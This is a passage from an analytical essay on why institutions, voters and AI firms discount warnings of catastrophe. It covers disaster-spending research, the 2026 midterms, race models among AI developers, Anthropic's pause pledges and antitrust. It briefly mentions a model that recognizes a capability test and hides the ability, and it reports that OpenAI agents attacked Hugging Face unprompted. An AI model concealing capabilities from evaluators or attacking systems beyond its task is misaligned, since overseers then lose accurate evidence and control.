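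Early rules may also aim at the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training and from extra computing power during use. A law that limited only the size of training runs would have missed much of this progress. By the time lawmakers noticed, companies and officials might have invested too much in the law to want it changed.

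Hanemann's point about learning also complicates the case for a pause. If researchers must build dangerous systems to learn how they behave, a pause delays the evidence along with the danger, and everyone faces the same decision when it ends. This is only partly true of AI, because researchers still understand little about how existing models work and could study them during a pause. It is uncertain whether they would learn enough to justify the delay.

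Together these arguments make a strong case against a long pause or a detailed permanent law, unless supporters can show why it would reduce the danger. They are much weaker against outside testing, incident reporting and plans for shutting a system down. These measures cost little, officials can revise them, and they produce information that waiting alone might not. In 2025 several developers had no proof that their new models were dangerous, but their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with added safeguards.

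### How fast progress changes the value of waiting

In the earlier example, it made sense to wait a year for a study if a real danger had less than a 19% chance of striking first. If the danger is equally likely to strike at any moment and takes ten years on average, its chance of striking in the first year is about 10%, so the official should wait. If it takes two years on average, the chance is 39%, and he should act now. If he thinks the two averages are equally likely to be right, the chance is about 24%, so he should still act now. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030. An official who doesn't know which will happen can't plan only for the slow case.

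Fast progress matters partly because some evidence can't keep up with it. Some results may come faster, since researchers get stronger models to test sooner and can use AI in their own work, but they can't speed up a study that follows people for two years. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By May 2026, a system could complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a person about three hours. If a two-year study began with any of these systems, people would be using very different ones by the time it ended.

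Officials also need time to put protection in place after the evidence arrives. If a study takes a year and passing a law takes another, society is exposed for two years. Even a danger that takes ten years on average to cause harm has an 18% chance of doing so in that time, which is almost enough to make waiting a mistake.

They can shorten the second delay by deciding in advance what they will do. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer might promise that if a model is shown to be able to help a novice make a weapon, it will not release the model without particular safeguards. This imposes little burden unless the danger appears, so it keeps much of the benefit of waiting. But it depends on a test that detects the ability, and a model that recognizes the test may not display that ability.

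## How elections and careers reward discounting a warning

A precaution can be worth its cost to the public but not to the official who has to approve it. Take again the $10 million measure that would avoid a $1 billion loss, which is worth its cost to the public at any risk above 1%. Suppose the money comes out of the official's own budget, while a disaster would cost her only 5% of the total loss. She then weighs $10 million against $50 million, so acting pays for her only if the risk is above 20%. This is her private threshold. For someone who bears a share a of the cost C and a share b of the loss L, it is

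aC / (bL).

Her threshold is higher than the public's because she bears a larger share of the cost than of the loss. If she bore 5% of each, the two thresholds would be the same. When the risk is between 1% and 20%, she can believe a warning completely and still do better for herself by ignoring it.

A short term of office makes this worse. Suppose the measure would last twenty years, a disaster is equally likely in any of them, and the official will leave in four. Even if a disaster were certain to come within the twenty years, the chance of it coming before she left would be only 20%, so she would just break even by acting if she ignored what happened afterward. A larger disaster also widens the gap between her threshold and the public's, because she can lose her job only once. If the possible loss were $100 billion, the public's threshold would fall to 0.01%, but hers would stay at 20%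 if she had no more to lose than before.

She may also worry about being blamed for waste if she acts and the danger isn't real, or for negligence if she doesn't act and it is. If blame for negligence would hurt her nine times as much, acting is better for her whenever the risk is above 10%. But if she has only a one-in-five chance of still being in office when the disaster comes, that threshold rises to 36%. Because of the prevention paradox, people may also call a successful precaution wasteful even when the danger was real. Blame can also make officials too cautious, since it may not match what a measure costs or prevents.

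Company managers have similar incentives, such as the bonuses for low injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery. A manager who shares the prevailing view is also wrong along with others if it proves false, whereas one who stops work over a false alarm is wrong alone.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward presidents for protecting them. They matched the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 counties. For each election, they counted the previous three years' spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better there when spending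 had risen.

More relief did win votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of relief. The government usually spent less than $2 per person on preparedness in those three years, so voters may not have noticed it. But Healy and Malhotra found no sign that larger projects won votes either.

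Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage the unrewarded spending prevented. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. The increase cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million in damage, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle. Flood defences and similar projects keep preventing damage after that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Allowing for 6% wear and 4% interest a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15.

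This figure is famous but uncertain. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone puts it anywhere from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for projects the government chose to fund. If the government funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would be worth less. Even $3 for each dollar would be a good return, though.

Federal disaster spending has followed the votes. According to Washington University in St. Louis, 3% of it went to preparedness from 1985 to 2010 and 97% to relief. Healy and Malhotra's figures for 1985 to 2004 put the preparedness share still at only about 6%. The split alone doesn't prove that the government spent too little on preparedness, because a single large disaster can require a great deal of relief. The estimated return on preparedness is better evidence of whether the government spent too little.

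The article's title calls voters myopic, but its tests count against the most obvious meaning, that voters forget quickly. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason was probably not that a later president got the credit. Longer terms of office might therefore change little.

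Disaster relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to collective purposes, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris. Perhaps voters were rewarding the government for sending them money, and had no particular preference for relief over prevention. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

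### What Americans say they want

When researchers ask Americans, most prefer disaster prevention to relief. Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg surveyed 3,000 people in 2021 and ran a follow-up survey in 2023. They varied the wording and order of their questions. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. A majority also wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or another sacrifice. The results held across parties and levels of education.

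These results and the election results can both be true, because a voter can reward a policy only if she notices it, knows who was responsible and cares enough to change her vote. Suppose 69,000 of a county's 100,000 voters prefer prevention. If 2% of those 69,000 have heard of a new levee, and one in twenty of those who have heard of it changes their vote because of it, the levee wins 69 votes. If the government instead sends relief cheques to 5,000 voters, all of them know about it. If one in twenty changes their vote, the cheques win 250 votes, even though most voters in the county prefer prevention.

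A referendum removes much of this difficulty because voters decide on the policy itself. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the spending would not directly benefit people there. The vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument, so it may overstate how willing people are to pay for prevention when there has been no recent disaster.

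Some voters may also underestimate how well prevention works. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who read only a sentence about disaster damage gave preparedness $44.4 million on average. Others also read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and gave preparedness $5.25 million more. A third group, which read about ways to provide relief, divided the money almost exactly as the first group did.

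Information helps only a little. People who had just read that preparation could have prevented 93% of the cost of a famous disaster still gave about half the money to relief. Short and his colleagues reasonably object that this doesn't show opposition to prevention, since people wanted to give it a far larger share than the government does.

In another part of the survey, people considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Support averaged 6.3 out of 10 when the dam cost $14 million and 6.8 when it cost $2 million, so a politician who finds a much cheaper way to protect people may get little extra credit. People who had lived through disasters did not give more to preparedness than others did, so a warning shot may not change voters' priorities, even among the people it harms.

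A US programme called Project Impact suggests that governments can make prevention easier to notice. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, and Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the party's vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. But the agency chose the communities, which may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

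### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

In an NBC exit poll from the elections of 3 November 2026, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes in the same elections, AI came last, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The results probably differ because a voter can call many things major factors, but few would put AI ahead of the economy.

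Opposing a data centre is also different from fearing what AI systems might do. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. When they explained why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. But the two attitudes overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those who think so oppose having a data centre nearby.

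Voters acted on this view where they could vote on it directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. As with California's flood defences, people could support a policy even if it would not have decided their vote for a candidate. But these measures concerned local construction, so they are weak evidence of whether voters would support compulsory tests of AI models.

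It is harder to tell whether candidates gained from the issue. Democrats who campaigned against data centres won a Senate seat in Ohio and the governorship of Texas, but Democrats did well across the country. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election and lost. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also grew more sceptical of data centres, and won. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. This link remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but some people may have turned against data centres because President Trump supported them.

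Politicians can therefore probably win votes by opposing a visible data centre, but the elections provide no clear evidence that they can win votes by reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Talking about that risk does not prevent a candidate from winning. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned technology executives who warn that AI could cause human extinction while they build bunkers. But a politician who wants credit for acting on AI may do better to block a data centre than to pay for testing, even if the company then builds it in another state. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters' preference for visible protection may likewise have led the government to spend too much on airline security after 2001.

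### What the political money did

Two networks of political groups tried to influence Congress on AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives most of the figures below.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | The investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others |
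| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, it could have expected 38 wins from those seats alone. It did worse with its riskier choices. A linked group spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine losses for AI and cryptocurrency groups in the first twelve competitive races with a result. However, much of these groups' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $64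 million on Ohio's Senate race.

The $8 million campaign against Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, probably had effects beyond one seat. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. Nobody can show that the campaign defeated him, especially since the other side spent nearly twice as much. But other lawmakers could see that writing an AI law might bring an expensive campaign against them. Sacha Haworth, a critic of the industry quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, believes the purpose was to intimidate them. If so, the campaign was meant to make AI laws riskier for the lawmakers who write them, without changing the burden those laws would place on the public.

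Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought its money would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts the group's spending on primaries at $27.38 million. A primary usually has fewer voters than a general election, so even a politician in a safe seat has reason to fear a well-funded primary rival.

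The attack on Bores also caused problems for the industry. Employees at OpenAI objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, though he had already given the same amount. The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

Public First's money may have made it less risky for lawmakers to support regulation, since they can now hope for help against such attacks. Two of the candidates it helped, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, had been architects of major state AI laws. Rutinel's case is more informative because he defeated a sitting Republican and, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), made his record on AI central to his campaign. He also benefited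 from a good year for Democrats, so his victory shows that a politician can act on AI and win, but not that his work on AI won him votes.

The industry's side has an easier task in Congress, because it only has to stop laws from passing. A bill on AI regulation needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and normally the president's signature, so 41 senators can block it. UA.News reports that Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

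## How competition keeps firms from stopping

Executives who believe a warning may still carry on because they expect their rivals to. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, gave the best-known defence of this in July 2007, just before the financial crisis: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He resigned that November, after the bank's estimate of its losses on mortgage securities had risen from a few hundred million dollars to $8 billion.

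### What Prince meant

Prince's remark was about loans to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies, though many people take it as a confession about mortgages. In 2010 he told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Citigroup could have lost market share or important staff if it had withdrawn, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the blog Naked Capitalism. It would have been "impossible", he said, to tell his bankers to sit out "and expect to have any people left." He also said he had asked regulators to restrain the whole industry, though the blog's writer wanted to see evidence of that.

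Prince gave a different account of the mortgage securities, which did far more to end his career. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he imagined telling his head of trading to sell top-rated securities because he feared the worst property crash since the Depression. "I think I would have sounded like a lunatic," he said. The rating agencies thought the securities extremely safe, and several regulators had staff inside the bank. Prince could hold back when he saw a danger, as he had when he turned down a deal with the mortgage lender Ameriquest and told his consumer lenders not to make low-quality loans.

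By his own account, Prince saw the risk in buyout loans but kept lending because others did, while he did not see the risk in the mortgage securities. Both claims help him defend his record. If they are true, a better warning might have helped with the mortgages but would have done little about the buyout loans.

### Rajan's warning

Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had described the pressure on bankers two years earlier, when he presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that investors judge managers against their peers, which gives managers two bad incentives. One is to take risks that raise returns in ordinary years but are ruinous on the rare occasions they go wrong. The other is to copy one another, because a manager who fails along with everyone else gets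 little of the blame.

Suppose a strategy earns two percentage points a year more than a careful one, but has a 5% chance each year of losing 60%. On average, it leaves investors about 1.1 points a year worse off than the careful one. But 77% of the managers who use it will get through five years without that loss, and all of them will look better than a careful rival, whose clients may have left by then.

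Rajan warned that lending between banks could freeze and cause a full financial crisis, as happened in 2007 and 2008. He suggested holding back part of managers' pay until the long-run results of their decisions were known. The conference was a tribute to Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve and an advocate of light regulation, and most of the discussion of Rajan's paper was hostile. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called its premise misguided. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, was one of the few who defended it.

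In fairness to the audience, Rajan gave no date and did not single out American mortgages. But he had explained why bankers might take too much risk even if they understood it, and that explanation applied wherever the losses might fall.

### Why neither firm stops alone

Two firms can both want to stop and still both go on. Suppose they are developing a dangerous product for a market worth 100. If both race or both hold back, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each firm that races also adds 20 to the loss that both can expect from a disaster. One firm's result then depends on the two decisions as follows:

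| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 50 | −10 |
| Firm races | 70 | 10 |

Whatever its rival does, the firm is better off by 20 if it races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 10 each, although each would get 50 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A severe enough warning could make a firm stop racing. Racing wins the firm an extra 40 of the market, so it would stop, even if its rivals continued, if it believed that racing added more than 40 to its own expected loss. But if most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the firm's own expected loss may never rise that much.

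The problem is easier if most of the danger comes from the first firm to race. Suppose the first adds 45 to each firm's expected loss and the second adds only 15. A firm that expects its rival to hold back now gets 50 by holding back and 45 by racing, so it holds back. If it expects its rival to race, it loses 35 by holding back and only 10 by racing, so it races. To hold back, each firm only needs to be confident that the other will too.

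### Riding a bubble

Timing makes stopping even harder in a financial bubble. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) how well-informed traders can keep a bubble going. In their model, an asset's price rises above its worth, and traders discover this one after another. None knows whether he found out before or after most of the others. No trader is rich enough to burst the bubble alone, but it bursts once a certain share of them have sold.

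A trader who sells too early misses the remaining gains, and one who sells too late is caught in the crash. Suppose staying in for another month earns 1.5% if the bubble lasts and loses 30% if it bursts. If h is the chance that it bursts that month, staying is worthwhile as long as

1.5 × (1 − h) > 30 × h,

which means h must be below about 4.8%. A trader who has just discovered the bubble thinks it likely that many others have not, so he puts the chance of a crash below that and stays. Since every trader reasons in this way, each waits for some time after finding out, and the bubble can keep growing after enough of them know about it to burst it. Telling them that the price is too high would change little. A public event can end the bubble, even if it contains no new information, because it gives them a common moment to sell.

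Some evidence suggests that professionals behave this way. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004) that hedge funds held large positions in technology stocks in the late 1990s and reduced many of them before prices fell.

### Did Wall Street know about housing?

Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked for signs of the same behaviour before the housing crash. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), they traced the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of turning mortgages into securities. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property.

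Most of the securitization managers seem to have believed in the housing market. They didn't sell their homes in time, and during the boom they were more likely than the others to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one. Their property did worse overall. Managers who knew a crash was coming should have sold in time, or at least avoided buying more property.

The test has limits. Large bonuses may have encouraged the managers to buy, although anyone who expected a crash had good reason to wait. The sample also did not include chief executives, who may have had different information. But the result supports Prince's claim that he did not see the danger in mortgage securities, and it counts against the popular idea that Wall Street as a whole saw the crash coming and carried on anyway.

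Competition may still have helped produce the mistaken beliefs. Firms that were optimistic about housing grew and hired during the boom, while pessimists lost business or left. Someone whose income depends on rising house prices may also find it easy to believe that prices will rise.

Several leaders of AI companies are more like Prince with his buyout loans, because they say publicly that they are building something dangerous. More evidence of the danger may not stop them if they already accept it and worry about what their rivals will do.

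### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

A trader who sells early escapes the crash, but a company that stops building AI is still exposed to a disaster that a rival's system causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) bases its model of the race to artificial general intelligence on this difference.

Two players compete, and the first to deploy its system becomes the leader. It pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the players share a prize V, with a fraction S going to the follower and the rest to the leader. If the system isn't safe, both suffer a loss D. Their expected results are:

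Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys if leading is better than following. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same on both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is the condition

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose, for example, that deploying costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. Each player will deploy for any prize above 12.5. If the prize is 100 and a disaster would cost each player 1,000, the leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200. Each would therefore rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If a disaster would cost each player 10,000, the expected losses are 1,930 and 2,000, so leading is still better by 70.

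Players deploy at an expected loss across a range of prizes that Tan calls the "suicide region". The range widens as the disaster gets worse. In this example, it runs from 12.5 to about 262 when the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, and from 12.5 to about 2,512 when the loss is 10,000. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to keep the peace, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

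In this model, players do not slow down when warned that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. Warning them that it is more likely can slow the race, because a leader whose system fails wins no prize. But with a prize of 100, they would stop only if they believed the chance of disaster was above 90%.

These results depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. In the earlier payoff table, a firm that held back made a disaster less likely, so a bad enough warning could stop the firm from deploying. Which model fits therefore depends on whether a company's restraint makes anyone safer. Restraint might do so if rivals followed the company's example, or if the extra time led to better safety research that rivals could use.

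The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower could expect 40% of the prize, the players would deploy only for a prize above 62.5. If it could expect half, neither would hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both earned large revenues from similar products, so coming second has not been ruinous so far. But Tan's claim is about much more powerful systems, and nobody has yet seen how a market for those would work.

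If the players disagree about whose system is safer, the size of the disaster, D, does matter, and a larger one may make the race worse. A player who thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% has an extra reason to lead, worth a tenth of D, so it races harder the worse it expects a disaster to be. Tan cites Dario Amodei's case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier as an example. By the same formula, a company would hold back if it thought its rival was more careful, but founders of AI companies rarely seem to think so.

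Warning shots could still slow the race, although Tan concludes that they will fail because the winner will still take everything. A warning shot could persuade governments to impose either of the remedies Tan proposes, which are to make the leader liable for the harm it causes and to have the winner share the prize. A warning also has a better chance before the race is under way. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, two players can settle on restraint if the disaster risk outweighs the advantage of being first.

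### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised that if its safeguards could not keep up, it would pause the training of more powerful models regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy lets Anthropic avoid the worst outcome in the payoff table, holding back while a rival races. It also makes the company least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is when everyone has the most reason to cut corners. If Tan is right that a rival would deploy anyway, the old promise would have achieved little. But withdrawing it did some harm if restraint can spread to other companies or buy time for research.

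A company can promise instead to stop if the others do. Lawfare quotes a leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is better than nothing, because rivals would then know that they would not be stopping alone. But if every company made only this promise, all could keep it and go on racing, since each would be waiting for the others. Like the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, they would need to act at the same time.

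### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed. Prince had feared that his bankers would leave if Citigroup held back. An AI company whose researchers want slower progress may have less reason to fear this, and could even lose staff by going too fast.

In September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. With current models, he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

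Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training.

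Dario Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him in general. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the idea. None of them promised to slow down by a particular amount. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips the companies train on, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

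### What had changed by December

In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR's researchers thought that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

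On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Smaller research projects continue. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not made enough progress by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

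Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay could use up almost half of that lead. But the delay is modest compared with the acceleration that METR found. At twice its old speed, Anthropic makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, and would need about seven and a half months even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks.

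Anthropic also does not let any new model that advances the frontier help develop more capable models until 14 days after its training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would slow the whole industry, including one that would impose a similar waiting period on every frontier developer, initially for 60 to 90 days.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They want to limit how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as companies prove they can control each level. A longer version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI wants common rules because cautious companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. But the proposal doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

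Google seems not to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Google frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Models released in the autumn were probably well into development before Amodei's first essay appeared, so the count is weak evidence of how Google responded to it.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may be due to the company joining a major share index that same day. Shareholders can also accept a six-week delay much more easily than a year-long one.

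Some critics think companies like Anthropic make the race worse even when they behave better than their rivals. Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a successful company's good practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei has evidence that rivals copy some practices, since OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators within hours. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's success has hastened its rivals' work.

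### Checking that a rival has slowed

A company is more likely to hold back if it can tell whether the others are doing so. Suppose the figures in the payoff table are monthly, and two firms agree to hold back for two years. Each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. Keeping the agreement earns a firm 24 × 50 = 1,200. If it cheats from the start and its rival finds out after m months, it earns

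70m + 10(24 − m) = 240 + 60m.

That is more than 1,200 only if the cheating stays hidden for over 16 months. But if a four-month lead were enough to win the market for good, evaluators would have to detect cheating much sooner. If the agreement has a fixed end date, a firm also has more reason to cheat in the last months, when the other firm has little time left to respond.

Outsiders can't rely on what companies publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration suggests that evaluators with inside access can help, because it included a finding that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. But Anthropic had invited METR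 in, and a company with more to hide might not invite evaluators.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, since Prince said Citigroup had such supervisors too. But bank supervisors had to judge whether complicated securities were safe, which almost nobody got right. An evaluator who only has to check whether a company has started a training run has an easier job.

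The companies would first have to agree on what counts as slowing down. Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued its smaller experiments. A less careful company could make most of its progress through such experiments. OpenAI proposes to track how well models predict the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare.

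### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. The payoff table could also describe a price-fixing cartel, whose members make more money by holding back together than by competing. An agreement to release new models less often could leave customers paying the same price for an older product. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit made this complaint against the four companies in September.

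Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law to let rivals discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both an exemption and new regulations, because the regulations could keep out competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

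Part of the disagreement comes from treating information sharing and a joint slowdown as the same kind of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that government guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw in a model is similar and probably legal. The guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a joint slowdown would require. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate about whether such an agreement needed special protection.

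In the payoff table, both firms would be better off if both held back, but each does worse by holding back on its own. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He is right that the law lets any company slow down by itself, but he overlooks the disadvantage of doing so alone.

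Suspicion of the companies' motives is also reasonable. Each new generation of models costs much more than the last, so a joint slowdown could save the companies a lot of money as well as make everyone safer. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these a company wants more, and an exemption would serve both. A law that sets the same waiting period for every company is easier to defend, because companies could obey it without having to agree on anything. Prince said he had wanted regulators to do something similar for buyout loans. Congress could also exempt new competitors far from the frontier, which would answer part of Ferguson's objection.

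### Rivalry with China

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

But he also estimates that American companies are usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That would let them slow down for a while without losing the lead. If a company developed two generations of models a year and the law made it wait 60 to 90 days after each, it would lose at most four to six months a year. The lead would then last between one and three years if China did not slow down. In practice it should last longer, because companies could still use the older models for research and would continue their safety work during the wait.

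Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping the theft of American models. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures leave room for reasonable precautions at home. They would slow China down without its consent, so they are useful if no agreement is possible.

Chip controls could also make an agreement less likely. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a plan in which the United States slows down only as far as its lead allows while denying them the chips to catch up. But if the United States eased the controls to win their trust, it would shorten the lead that lets it slow down before China agrees.

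## How preparedness decays between crises

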